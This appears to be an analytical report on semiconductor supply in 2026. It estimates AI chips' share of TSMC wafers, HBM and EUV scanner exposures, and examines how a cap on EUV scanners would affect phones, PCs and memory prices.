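TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at an estimated $20,000 each. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes, so Epoch AI divides by 0.9 to get about 445,000 wafers worldwide.

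For the accelerators, Epoch AI starts from the number of chips each designer sold, which it estimates largely from company revenue. It adds chips that were still in stock or in production, and 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that Nvidia wrote off after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. It also assumes that TSMC finished the wafers about ten weeks before the sale of the finished chip. Then it converts chips into wafers:

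wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

A die is a piece of silicon cut from the wafer. Die yield is the fraction of dies that work, and packaging yield is the fraction that survive packaging.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range, such as $17,000 to $22,000 for the price of a 3-nanometre wafer. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a random value for every input, calculates the share, and repeats this 10,000 times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results give the range of uncertainty.

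The simulation can't correct a mistake in the model. For example, Epoch AI uses the same range of 3-nanometre prices for every quarter, so if TSMC charged more in some quarters, the wafer counts for those quarters are too high. But Epoch AI's method gives 1.28 million wafers for TSMC's 3-nanometre shipments in 2025, 8% more than the 1.19 million figure from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that Patel founded. That difference is too small to matter much here.

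Epoch AI's estimates of AI accelerators' share of advanced logic wafers have varied slightly. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for both 2024 and 2025, while its fuller methodology gives 7.1% for 2024 and about 10% for 2025. The original 12% estimate for 2025 and the later 10% both come to roughly 0.4 million accelerator wafers, because the first was a share of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers and the second is a share of about 3.8 million.

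These estimates of AI's total use are low because Epoch AI doesn't track accelerators from companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. It leaves those chips in "Other", along with Apple's and Qualcomm's phone chips. The estimates also leave out the ordinary processors (CPUs) that run AI servers and the chips that connect them.

They are also getting old. In late November 2026, the data in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still ended with the fourth quarter of 2025. Other figures suggest rapid growth since then. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's overview of its research, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Wafer use grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips provide more computing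 power per wafer, but AI's share of advanced logic is now surely well above 10%.

Of the two shares of about 90%, the HBM share matters more for an EUV cap, because HBM, like other recent DRAM, needs EUV. CoWoS packaging doesn't, because its wiring is much coarser than the circuits on a processor, so AI companies could use all the CoWoS capacity without using any EUV scanner time. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' share of HBM reached 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Some of the rest went into other companies' accelerators, so it is reasonable to count all HBM as AI use.

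### Why the estimates for 2026 are so much higher

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) forecasts that AI will take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes (N3) in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures differ from Epoch AI's mostly because they cover different nodes and years.

In 2025, most accelerators didn't use N3. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 all used TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which includes the processes it sells as 4-nanometre. TSMC used N3 mainly for phone and PC chips, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than the accelerators of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD combined. The main accelerator families are moving to N3 in 2026. Google and AMD began the move in 2025, and Nvidia and Amazon are joining them with Rubin and Trainium3.

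Chiam and colleagues also count more kinds of chip in their AI total, including AI server CPUs and networking chips such as the switches that connect accelerators. Nvidia's new Vera CPU is made on N3, as is some of the networking hardware sold with Rubin.

Their 2026 forecast can be put on roughly the same basis as Epoch AI's figure. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 N3 wafers for the last quarter of 2025, or about 1.5 million a year, and TSMC has been adding capacity. If TSMC makes 1.5 to 1.7 million N3 wafers in 2026, the forecast implies that AI will use 0.9 to 1 million of them. Blackwell and other accelerators on the 5-nanometre family might use another 0.3 to 0.6 million, which is a guess based on the 0.4 million or so that accelerators used in 2025. The world's output at 3 to 5 nanometres would be a little over 4 million wafers, so AI's share would be about a third.

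Changing the node alone lowers "just under 60%" to about a third. The remaining rise, from a tenth in 2025 to that third, comes from real growth and from the wider definition of an AI chip. Chiam and colleagues don't say how many of the wafers are for CPUs and networking, so it's hard to tell how much of the rise is growth and how much is the definition.

The 86% forecast for 2027 could also make the EUV capacity left for phones look smaller than it is. Some phone makers are moving from N3 to N2, TSMC's next node, which also needs EUV, so AI could fill nearly all of N3 while phones still use a good deal of EUV elsewhere. But Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is speeding up the move, and that companies staying on N3 are unlikely to get all the wafers they want.

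### Scanners per gigawatt

AI companies usually describe their plans in gigawatts of data-centre power, and Patel has worked out how many scanners a gigawatt requires. His total of about 2 million exposures for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips breaks down as follows:

| Wafers for one gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55,000 at 3 nm | 20 | 1.1 million |
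| 6,000 at 5 nm | 10–14 | 0.06–0.08 million |
| 170,000 of DRAM | about 5 | 0.8 million |
| All | | about 2 million |

Patel gave the wafer counts, the figure of 20 exposures and the total of 2 million exposures. The range for 5 nanometres comes from Live in the Future, a less authoritative website, but it hardly affects the result because there are so few 5-nanometre wafers. The rest of the 2 million works out to just under five exposures per DRAM wafer.

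That agrees well with ASML's own planning. Harchandani (2024), in *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*, a presentation to ASML's investors, gave 2025 averages of five EUV exposures for DRAM and 19 to 21 for advanced logic. The 20 exposures at 3 nanometres may be too few for some chips, since Live in the Future cites an estimate of roughly 25 EUV layers for N3B, the first version of N3. However, Chiam and colleagues note that the later N3E has far fewer.

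The 55,000 wafers also seem about right. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 could instead make about 0.7 million Rubin chips, or a little over six per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 Rubin chips. A gigawatt divided among them is about 2.9 kilowatts each, which is plausible for a chip and its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. This only checks that the two figures are consistent, since both come from Patel's firm.

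Patel assumes that each scanner processes 75 wafers an hour with 90% uptime. At that rate, making 2 million exposures in a year requires 3.4 scanners, which he rounds to 3.5. The same scanners can make the chips for another gigawatt the following year. The scanners cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the data centre.

Patel expected chipmakers to have about 700 EUV scanners by 2030. If all of them made only AI chips, they could produce enough for 200 gigawatts of computing capacity a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he wants the company to add a gigawatt a week by then, which would require about 180 scanners, or a quarter of the total.

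These numbers depend heavily on the throughput figure of 75 wafers an hour. ASML lists the NXE:3800E's top speed as 230 wafers an hour, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts it at 195 before an upgrade. At 230 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need about one scanner instead of 3.4.

| Average wafers an hour | Exposures per scanner in a year | Scanners for one gigawatt a year |
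| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.39 million | 5.1 |
| 75 (Patel) | 0.59 million | 3.4 |
| 150 | 1.18 million | 1.7 |
| 230 (ASML's top rating) | 1.81 million | 1.1 |

ASML's data from earlier years suggest that Patel is much closer to the truth than ASML's rating is. According to *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by ASML staff, chipmakers had exposed 59 million wafers on ASML's EUV machines by the end of 2021 and 111 million by the end of 2022, which makes 52 million exposures in 2022. ASML had shipped 127 machines by the start of that year and 181 by the end, so the average machine made between 340,000 and 410,000 exposures. At 90% uptime, this is only 43 to 52 wafers an hour, although ASML rated the machines at 112 to 160.

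Part of the gap probably comes from layers that need more light than the 30 millijoules per square centimetre at which ASML measures throughput. Some of the machines shipped in 2022 were still being set up, and a fab can't always have a wafer waiting for every scanner. Some machines did much better than the average. Maas and colleagues report that 51 exposed more than half a million wafers each in 2022, and that one exposed more than 3,000 in a day, or over 125 an hour.

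Newer machines are faster, so the average has probably risen since. ASML said in an earnings call (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*) that it expected customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of new machines. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour looks reasonable for the whole fleet in 2026, and perhaps a little low. An average of 50 wafers an hour would mean 5 scanners per gigawatt, and an average of 100 would mean 2.5.

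Scanner speed affects how many machines are needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips, but not AI's share of the exposures, because a faster scanner also prints phone chips faster.

### An estimate by product

One can estimate that share by multiplying the number of wafers for each kind of product by the number of EUV exposures each wafer needs. ASML's figures seem to allow a quick estimate. Harchandani's model for 2025 has 0.7 million advanced logic wafers (7 nanometres or newer) and 1.7 million DRAM wafers a month. At 20 exposures per logic wafer and five per DRAM wafer, they would need about 270 million exposures a year.

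But that is far more than the 150 to 180 million that the fleet could make at Patel's rates at the start of 2026. The averages probably fit the newest processes better than all wafers, since chipmakers print many 7-nanometre chips without EUV and Chinese memory makers have no EUV scanners. The estimate below therefore uses wafer counts for particular nodes and assumes fewer exposures for most DRAM.

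For logic, AI chips use 0.9 to 1 million wafers at N3 and 0.3 to 0.6 million at 5 nanometres, as calculated above. Phones use 437,000 N3 wafers, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the rest of N3 goes mainly to CPUs, including those in PCs. At 5 nanometres, about 1.8 to 2.3 million wafers remain after AI's share. None of the sources divides these between phones and other products, so the estimate assumes that phones use between half and two-thirds.

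HBM will take an estimated 5 to 6 million DRAM wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues write that a 25% cut in consumer devices would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal to 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand. These percentages imply that HBM is about 9% of DRAM demand by capacity. HBM needs three to four times more wafers than other DRAM for the same capacity, so it takes between 22% and 28% of the roughly 22 million DRAM wafers in Harchandani's model for 2026.

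The number of EUV exposures per DRAM wafer is the weakest input because it varies widely between makers and generations. The estimate assumes three to five for HBM, which mostly goes into new accelerators, and one to four for commodity DRAM, which includes a lot of older and Chinese production. The lower ends of both ranges are guesses.

| Product, 2026 | Wafers (millions) | EUV exposures per wafer | Exposures (millions) |
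| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI logic | 1.2–1.6 | 20 at N3, 10–14 at 5 nm | 21–29 |
| Phone processors | 1.3–2.0 | 20 at N3, 10–14 at 5 nm | 18–30 |
| PC processors and other logic | 0.8–1.4 | 20 at N3, 10–14 at 5 nm | 10–21 |
| HBM | 5–6 | 3–5 | 15–31 |
| Commodity DRAM | 16–17 | 1–4 | 16–69 |
| Total | 24–28 | | 80–180 |

The midpoints of the ranges add up to about 130 million exposures. AI logic and HBM together account for 48 million, or 37%. If every uncertain number were wrong in the same direction, their share could be as low as 23% or as high as 58%. Most of that spread comes from commodity DRAM, which may well use more EUV than any other group in the table, even though each wafer needs little.

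The table leaves out chips on N2, which probably makes the figure for phones too low, since Apple is moving to that process. It also counts all commodity DRAM as non-AI, although AI servers use a lot of it. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia's new servers have 1,536 gigabytes of commodity DRAM for each Vera CPU, three times as much as the previous generation. Each CPU serves two Rubin chips, which have 576 gigabytes of HBM between them. HBM needs more wafers per gigabyte, but commodity DRAM still accounts for 40% to 47% of the wafers used to make such a server's memory.

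The proportion is lower in older Blackwell servers, at about a quarter to a third. If AI servers in 2026 use half as many wafers of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, they need about 7 million more exposures, at 2.5 per wafer. That would bring AI's total to about 55 million exposures, or 42% of all EUV use.

Patel's figures give another estimate of AI's total. He expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, which suggests about 28 gigawatts worldwide. At 2 million exposures per gigawatt, this comes to 56 million. The result suggests that the estimate of 55 million is about the right size, but the closeness of the match is partly luck. Many of the chips installed in 2026 are Blackwells, which need fewer EUV exposures per wafer than Rubins, and chipmakers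 made some of them in 2025.

### What these shares mean for a cap

A use cap that removed a fifth of the 130 million exposures would cut 26 million. (The earlier estimate of 37 to 43 million for a similar cap is higher because it assumed the larger 2027 fleet, running at full capacity.) If AI chips took the whole cut, they would lose nearly half of their EUV use. If phone processors took the whole cut, no new ones could be made with EUV layers, because they use only about 24 million exposures. If every product lost a fifth, AI chips would lose 11 million exposures and everything else 15 million.

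If a cap cut EUV exposures equally across all products, halving AI's exposures would also mean halving those for phones, PCs and ordinary memory. If governments reserved capacity for those products, cutting total EUV use by about a fifth would be enough to halve AI's exposures.

AI's share is likely to rise further. If AI's share of N3 rose from just under 60% to 86% in 2027, AI logic would need 8 to 9 million more exposures even if TSMC's N3 output stayed the same, and TSMC plans to increase it. In 2024, Harchandani expected AI servers to need about 1 million DRAM wafers a month by 2030. They already need between 500,000 and 800,000, based on the figures above.

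A cap that froze total exposures would also become tighter over time for non-AI products. Harchandani expects the average to rise from five exposures per DRAM wafer in 2025 to between seven and ten in 2030, and from about 20 to between 25 and 30 for advanced logic. (He counts one exposure on a High NA machine as two ordinary ones.) The same number of exposures would then yield 29% to 50% fewer wafers of the newest DRAM, though each wafer would hold more memory, which would make up for at least part of the loss. Memory makers could also keep making older DRAM, which uses fewer EUV layers. Laptops would still work, but their memory would improve more slowly.

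## Why scanner time can move between AI chips and other chips

TSMC often makes phone processors and AI accelerators on the same production lines, using the same scanners, which makes it harder to protect phones from a cap. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Apple-TSMC*, call Fab 18 in Tainan "Apple's fab" because its 3-nanometre lines make the processors for recent iPhones and Macs. But Fab 18 had 45 customers in 2025, up from four in 2020. Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026), which summarises an interview with an industry expert, describes Nvidia as the backbone of demand for 3-nanometre wafers.

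### How a line switches products

A blank wafer can become any chip the line can make. To print an accelerator instead of a phone processor on the same node, the fab loads the accelerator's masks and its recipe, which is the settings each machine follows. The scanner's work hardly changes. Each field it sweeps has room for eight phone processors of 100 square millimetres or one very large accelerator die, and at 3 nanometres either kind of wafer takes about 20 EUV exposures.

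A fab can switch from one chip to another only on new wafers. Once it has printed the first layer of a phone chip, that wafer can't become anything else, and finishing it can take months. So if TSMC changed its plans in January, customers might not notice until the summer.

The new chip also needs a finished design for the node. The main accelerator families all have designs for N3 in 2026, so they compete with phones there. Most of them don't have N2 designs yet. Patel said in March that most AI designs for N2 were more than a year away, and that Apple would get the majority of that node's output in 2026. AI buyers therefore can't displace phone processors on N2 for a while, however much they are willing to pay.

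TSMC can also move capacity from one node to another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026), N3 reuses 85% to 90% of N5's tools, and TSMC is converting some N5 lines to N3. The conversion is fairly easy at Fab 18, which has four sections for each node. An N3 wafer needs more EUV exposures than an N5 wafer, so the scanner time for 100 N5 wafers is enough for only 50 to 70 N3 wafers. A mid-range phone chip on N5 could therefore lose capacity to an accelerator on N3.

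Even the layers of a single wafer can be split between fabs. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is shifting certain process layers, which they don't name, to other fabs to free N3 capacity. They expected its N3 lines to run at over 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. Global Semi Research describes what may be the same practice at Fab 15B in central Taiwan. TSMC had used that fab for 5- to 7-nanometre chips, and it had long been only about 70% full. Some of the equipment for back-end steps (probably the wiring above the transistors) suits both 5 and 3 nanometres, so TSMC moved work there from other fabs, and Fab 15B is now full.

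If only coarse layers move, the shift adds no EUV scanner time, but it frees floor space and other machines and lets TSMC run more wafers through the EUV scanners it already has in Tainan.

### What slows a switch down

Each layer has to line up with the one below it, and leading chipmakers keep the error to between 2 and 2.5 nanometres, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Every scanner has its own slight distortions, so fabs pair scanners with similar ones. Semiconductor Digest's *Expanding capabilities in existing fabs with lithography tool-matching*, an article about older equipment, shows that a scanner's best match can differ from layer to layer. Matching remained a problem at newer nodes. Raaijmakers reported in the Dutch magazine Bits & Chips in 2021 that logic makers wanted DUV scanners to match EUV scanners better for the 3-nanometre node.

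Scheduling also makes it harder to move scanner time between chips. A lithography machine must process a given family of jobs regularly to stay qualified for it, and after too long a gap the fab must do a qualification run, as *A new CP-approach for a parallel machine scheduling problem with time constraints* (2019) explains. Masks can also be a bottleneck. *Parallel Machine Scheduling with a Single Resource per Job* (2018) treats each mask as something only one machine can use at a time. To print the same accelerator layer on several scanners at once, a fab would need several copies of the mask.

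These constraints make it hard to switch a scanner between products from hour to hour, but they probably do little to stop TSMC from moving a tenth of its N3 output from phone chips to accelerators over a few months. Matching ties a scanner to particular layers of a node, and both kinds of chip have those layers.

Moving scanner time between logic and memory is much harder. Patel says chipmakers can't quickly convert a logic fab to DRAM, or a DRAM fab to logic. The scanners differ least, but the two kinds of fab need different machines for depositing and etching material, and in different proportions. Even a DRAM fab that moves to the next generation of DRAM needs a lot of new equipment. A company could move a scanner to another fab, but that would presumably take at least as long as delivering a new one. ASML needs many months to take a new scanner apart, fly it to the customer on several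 planes, then rebuild and test it.

For the first year or two of a cap, logic and memory would have largely separate supplies of scanner time. Making fewer phone processors at TSMC would not free scanner time for HBM. But ASML can send new scanners to either kind of fab, so a delivery cap would make TSMC and the memory makers compete for them.

Chipmakers also need cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production. TSMC plans to start making 3-nanometre chips at new fabs in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. Patel thought in March that cleanrooms would be the main bottleneck in 2026 and 2027, and that EUV scanners would be the main one by 2028 or 2029. ASML's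 forecast in October that it would fall short of demand in 2027 suggests that scanners may be scarce sooner.

A shortage of cleanrooms makes existing production lines more valuable. While TSMC can't add enough N3 capacity, any extra wafers for an AI company have to come out of another customer's share.

### How many accelerators the phone wafers could make

Chiam and colleagues calculated what would happen if phone makers gave up some of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for them in 2026. The last two columns below extend their results, using 500 working processors per wafer and Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt.

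| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s | Phone processors lost | AI data-centre capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million | 11 million | 0.4 gigawatts |
| 25% | 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million | 55 million | 2 gigawatts |

The 0.1 million in the first row is probably 0.14 million rounded down, since a fifth of the wafers should make a fifth of the chips.

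These amounts are fairly small. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts TSMC's N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, so the 25% case is about three weeks of production. It would add roughly 7% to the 28 or so gigawatts the world may install in 2026. Phone makers would lose the processors for 5% of all phones sold in a year, but 25% of those with an N3 chip.

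Chiam and colleagues expected higher memory prices to reduce phone sales, so that phone makers would cancel wafer orders and AI companies would take the wafers. They called the 25% case extreme, and TSMC's remarks a month later made it look even less likely. Wei said that demand had softened in the price-sensitive part of the phone market but that high-end phones were doing better. High-end phones use most of the N3 wafers.

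An accelerator also needs HBM and packaging, and cancelling phones frees only part of the capacity needed to make them. On Patel's figures, two gigawatts of Rubins need about 340,000 DRAM wafers. If each of the 55 million cancelled phones would have had 12 gigabytes of DRAM, which Patel believes is the figure for an iPhone, cancelling them would free 660 million gigabytes. The 0.7 million Rubins need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, which takes as many wafers as 600 to 800 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The CPUs beside them need another 540 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The cancelled phones would therefore free about half of the necessary memory capacity, if the memory makers were willing to switch it to AI. In March they had little reason to, because ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM. Chiam and colleagues thought AI companies would have to offer more for extra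 HBM.

Packaging could hold accelerators back too. Apple mostly uses TSMC's InFO process, which stacks the phone's memory on its processor, and Kundojjala and colleagues say Apple and Nvidia don't compete for the same packaging lines. Making fewer iPhones would therefore free no CoWoS capacity. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the CoWoS shortage was easing and that other companies could do some of the work. But in September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS, N3 and N2 were all still in short supply. TSMC was adjusting its allocations and had recently given Amazon's chip designers more N3 capacity.

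Patel doubts that AI companies can get much more capacity from phone and PC makers. He said these industries used to take most of the world's chips but have no more capacity to shift to AI. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with his own firm's forecast that AI will take a much larger share of N3 in 2027, but he was discussing growth up to 2030, and over that period he has a point. If AI companies took all 437,000 phone wafers, they could build about 8 gigawatts of data centres a year. At the rate Altman wants by 2030, OpenAI alone would build that much in about two months.

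Eight gigawatts matters much more under a cap. Suppose a use cap were meant to cut the AI chips made each year from 28 gigawatts' worth to 20. AI companies could undo the whole cut if they outbid phone makers for all their N3 wafers and found the memory and packaging. No new high-end phones would then be made on N3.

TSMC might not let that happen. Patel thinks it wouldn't drop Apple, but might supply slightly less than Apple ordered. He also says TSMC prefers to give wafers to CPU makers, whose demand is steadier, and that Nvidia got its large share partly by placing early orders that it couldn't cancel. Wei said TSMC doesn't "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among customers. But Chiam and colleagues say AI customers are getting clear priority over consumer electronics. TSMC's goodwill may therefore not protect phone makers' supply under a cap.

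### Why an exemption has to follow the wafer

If governments exempted some scanners to protect phones, chipmakers could easily get around the cap. Suppose ASML could ship extra scanners beyond the cap for phone chips. At Patel's rates, about 15 scanners could print all 437,000 phone wafers. TSMC could buy 15 exempt machines, move its phone wafers to them, and use the old scanners for accelerators. Those scanners could then print the 3-nanometre wafers for 8 gigawatts of data centres a year. Inspecting the exempt machines wouldn't reveal the switch, because they would print only phone chips.

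Exempting a whole fab would have a similar flaw. TSMC could process a few layers of accelerator wafers there and finish the wafers elsewhere, so the exempt fab would never ship an accelerator. TSMC already moves layers in a similar way to relieve its N3 lines.

The exemption therefore has to apply to the finished wafer. An exposure would be exempt only if the wafer ended up as phone chips, whichever scanner printed the layer, and every other exposure would count towards a limit. TSMC would then gain nothing by moving phone wafers between machines. But governments would have to count exposures on old scanners as well as new ones, so a delivery cap with a carve-out would need much the same records as a use cap. The carve-out would also depend on inspectors noticing if someone switched wafers.

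The temptation to cheat would be strong because wafers are a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. If the price of an N3 wafer doubled from about $20,000 to $40,000, a gigawatt of Rubins would cost an extra $1.1 billion, or about 2% of the $50 billion total. The same increase would add about $40 to the cost of each phone processor. Apple could probably absorb that, but the maker of a $300 phone would struggle. A tighter limit on AI wafers would also make an AI company willing to pay more for a wafer that counted as a phone wafer.

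Governments would also need a rule for exempt capacity that phone makers didn't use. Patel says Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it needed and cut back during the year. If AI companies could take the cancelled wafers, phone makers could pad their orders and push AI production over its limit. If AI companies couldn't take them, scanners would sometimes stand idle during a shortage. Idle scanners seem the better choice for a government that mainly wants to limit AI, although TSMC would strongly dislike it.

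### When a limit applies only to AI chips

If a limit applied only to AI chips, scanner time could move back towards phone chips, but phone makers might not want all of it. Halving AI's use of N3 would free 450,000 to 500,000 wafers a year, more than the 437,000 meant for phones in 2026. Phone makers would have to more than double their N3 orders to use them all.

Phone chip designers would surely take some of the freed wafers. Liu (2026), in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*, reports that the main designers of phone processors began moving selected flagships to 2 nanometres in 2026, partly to secure enough capacity and partly to offer a real upgrade. Because N2 is also in short supply, they may keep dividing their chips between nodes through 2027. The chips that stay on N3 could use freed wafers straight away.

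Beyond that, the makers of cheaper phones would have to move up to N3. At $20,000 a wafer, an N3 processor costs about $40 to make before packaging, which is a lot for a cheap phone. N3 prices might fall if AI companies bought less, but designing a chip for a new node takes a long time. PC and server CPUs could use some of the remaining capacity.

Phone makers may not be able to use capacity freed on newer nodes at first. TSMC designed A16, the successor to N2, for high-performance computing, and Kundojjala and colleagues expect phones to skip it. TSMC could probably still convert A16 lines for phones, since the fabs Tom's Hardware lists for A16 are also N2 fabs. N3 lines would take longer to convert. Global Semi Research says 3- and 2-nanometre equipment is highly compatible, but just installing 3-nanometre equipment in an existing building at Fab 15B was expected to take up to a year.

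Phones and AI accelerators should compete more directly again on A14, which TSMC is designing for both and plans to produce in volume from 2028. Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that Apple will take 67% of A14, compared with 48% of N2 and A16 together. If they are right, a limit on AI chips would free less capacity on A14 than on N3, but phone makers could use the A14 capacity without waiting for TSMC to convert a line.

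## What the 2026 shortage shows about phones, PCs and memory

A simple cap on EUV tools would not reserve any chips for phones or PCs. If customers wanted more chips than the scanners could print, chipmakers would raise prices until enough customers dropped out, starting with those least able to pay more. Something similar has happened in 2026 without a cap. AI companies have bought so much memory that phone and PC makers must pay several times the old price for theirs, and cheap phones are disappearing.

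### Who can pay more for an exposure

AI companies spend more per advanced wafer than phone buyers do. Patel's figures for a gigawatt of data centres imply about $900,000 of spending per 3-nanometre wafer. A wafer of 500 phone processors supports $500,000 of phone sales if each phone costs $1,000. It supports $293,000 at $586 per phone, the average price that the market research firm IDC forecasts for 2026 (Baburajan 2026, *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*).

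These figures ignore the exposures for memory. The estimates of DRAM demand and wafer output used earlier imply that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds about 2,700 gigabytes. With five EUV exposures per DRAM wafer, the comparison looks like this:

| Product | Price | EUV exposures | Dollars per exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gigawatt of AI data centres | $50 billion | 2 million | $25,000 |
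| Phone with an N3 processor and 12 GB of DRAM | $1,000 | 0.062 | $16,000 |
| Phone with a non-EUV processor and 4 GB of DRAM | $150 | 0.007 | $20,000 |

The cheap phone earns nearly as much per exposure as the data centre because it uses so little EUV. If every exposure cost $2,000 more, the data centre would cost 8% more, the cheap phone 10% more and the expensive phone 12% more.

Sales of cheap phones fall first because their buyers are the most sensitive to price. Someone who can barely afford a $150 phone may keep an old one if the price rises to $165, and the maker earns too little on each phone to absorb the added cost.

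AI companies have kept buying memory despite much larger price increases. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the big cloud companies will increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. Memory would account for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that memory already makes up a similar share, 54%, of the cost of a low-end phone's parts (cited in Baburajan), but phone makers have responded to higher prices by cutting production of cheap models.

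High memory prices also restrain AI companies. By TrendForce's figures, the cloud companies' spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while their spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. A cap could therefore slow AI by raising memory prices, but many cheap phones would probably disappear from the market first.

### Memory at four and a half times the price

DRAM makers' revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. That implies the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone makers' memory costs rose about 350%, which is almost the same increase.

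The average price across all DRAM works out at roughly $16 a gigabyte, up from $3.50 a year earlier. At those prices, 4 gigabytes for a cheap phone would cost about $62 instead of $14. The average includes HBM, so the actual price of phone memory may differ.

Prices are still rising, though more slowly. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise by 13–18% in the third quarter, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (2026). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) puts TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast at another 10–15% for ordinary DRAM. IDC expects memory prices to rise by 20–30% in that quarter.

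TrendForce expects smaller DRAM price increases in each half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce's quarterly ranges add up to a rise of between 8% and 31% over the year, so phone makers would still pay more for DRAM at the end of 2027 than they do now.

Contracts also affect who gets memory. According to IDC, long-term supply agreements and firm AI orders account for about half of available capacity. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of DRAM purchases. Buyers without such an agreement have to compete for the remaining supply at market prices.

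According to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a report on TrendForce's research, PC makers had agreed their memory supplies for 2026, but their supplies may shrink in 2027 as memory makers shift production to server memory. Phone makers' memory allocations remain tight even though they are making fewer phones.

These prices could also affect competition for new EUV scanners. TrendForce put third-quarter DRAM revenue at $192.6 billion. If memory makers process about 5.5 million wafers a quarter, they earn about $35,000 per wafer, or $7,000 per EUV exposure if each wafer needs five. TSMC earns about $1,000 per exposure on its N3 wafers, which sell for $20,000 and need 20 exposures each. The comparison is rough because memory makers sell finished chips and TSMC sells processed wafers. But under a delivery cap, memory makers could pay much more for a scanner than TSMC could at its present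 prices. TSMC would probably have to charge its customers more to compete for scanners, and AI companies could afford that more easily than most phone makers.

### Fewer phones and PCs

In IDC's latest forecast, from November 2026, phones under $200 account for the whole decline in phone sales between 2025 and 2027. The table's figures come from Baburajan's article and Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, except for the 2025 average price and PC total, which are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

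| | 2025 | 2027 forecast | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million | −66% |
| All other phones | 734 million | 773 million | +5% |
| All phones | 1,267 million | 953 million | −25% |
| Average phone price | $455 | $682 | +50% |
| PCs | 296 million | 227 million | −23% |

Sales of phones above $200 would rise, probably because higher prices push some models past $200 rather than because people want more expensive phones. A model that sold for $180 in 2025 and costs $220 in 2027 moves from the first row to the second, even if the same person buys it. The forecast loss of 353 million phones under $200 therefore overstates how many people will go without, and the total loss of 314 million phones is a better guide.

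The 50% rise in the average price is also partly due to cheap models disappearing. IDC expects the major brands to raise prices by 10–30% across their ranges. Even so, phone buyers would spend about $70 billion more in 2027 than in 2025 and get a quarter fewer phones.

The cheapest models are the most vulnerable because memory now makes up so much of their cost. Counterpoint estimates that it rose from 20% of the cost of a low-end phone's parts in the third quarter of 2025 to 54% now. If the other parts cost the same as before, parts that cost $100 then would cost $174 now. Few makers could add $74 to the price of a $150 phone and still sell many. Counterpoint expects sales of phones under $99 to fall by 36% in 2026.

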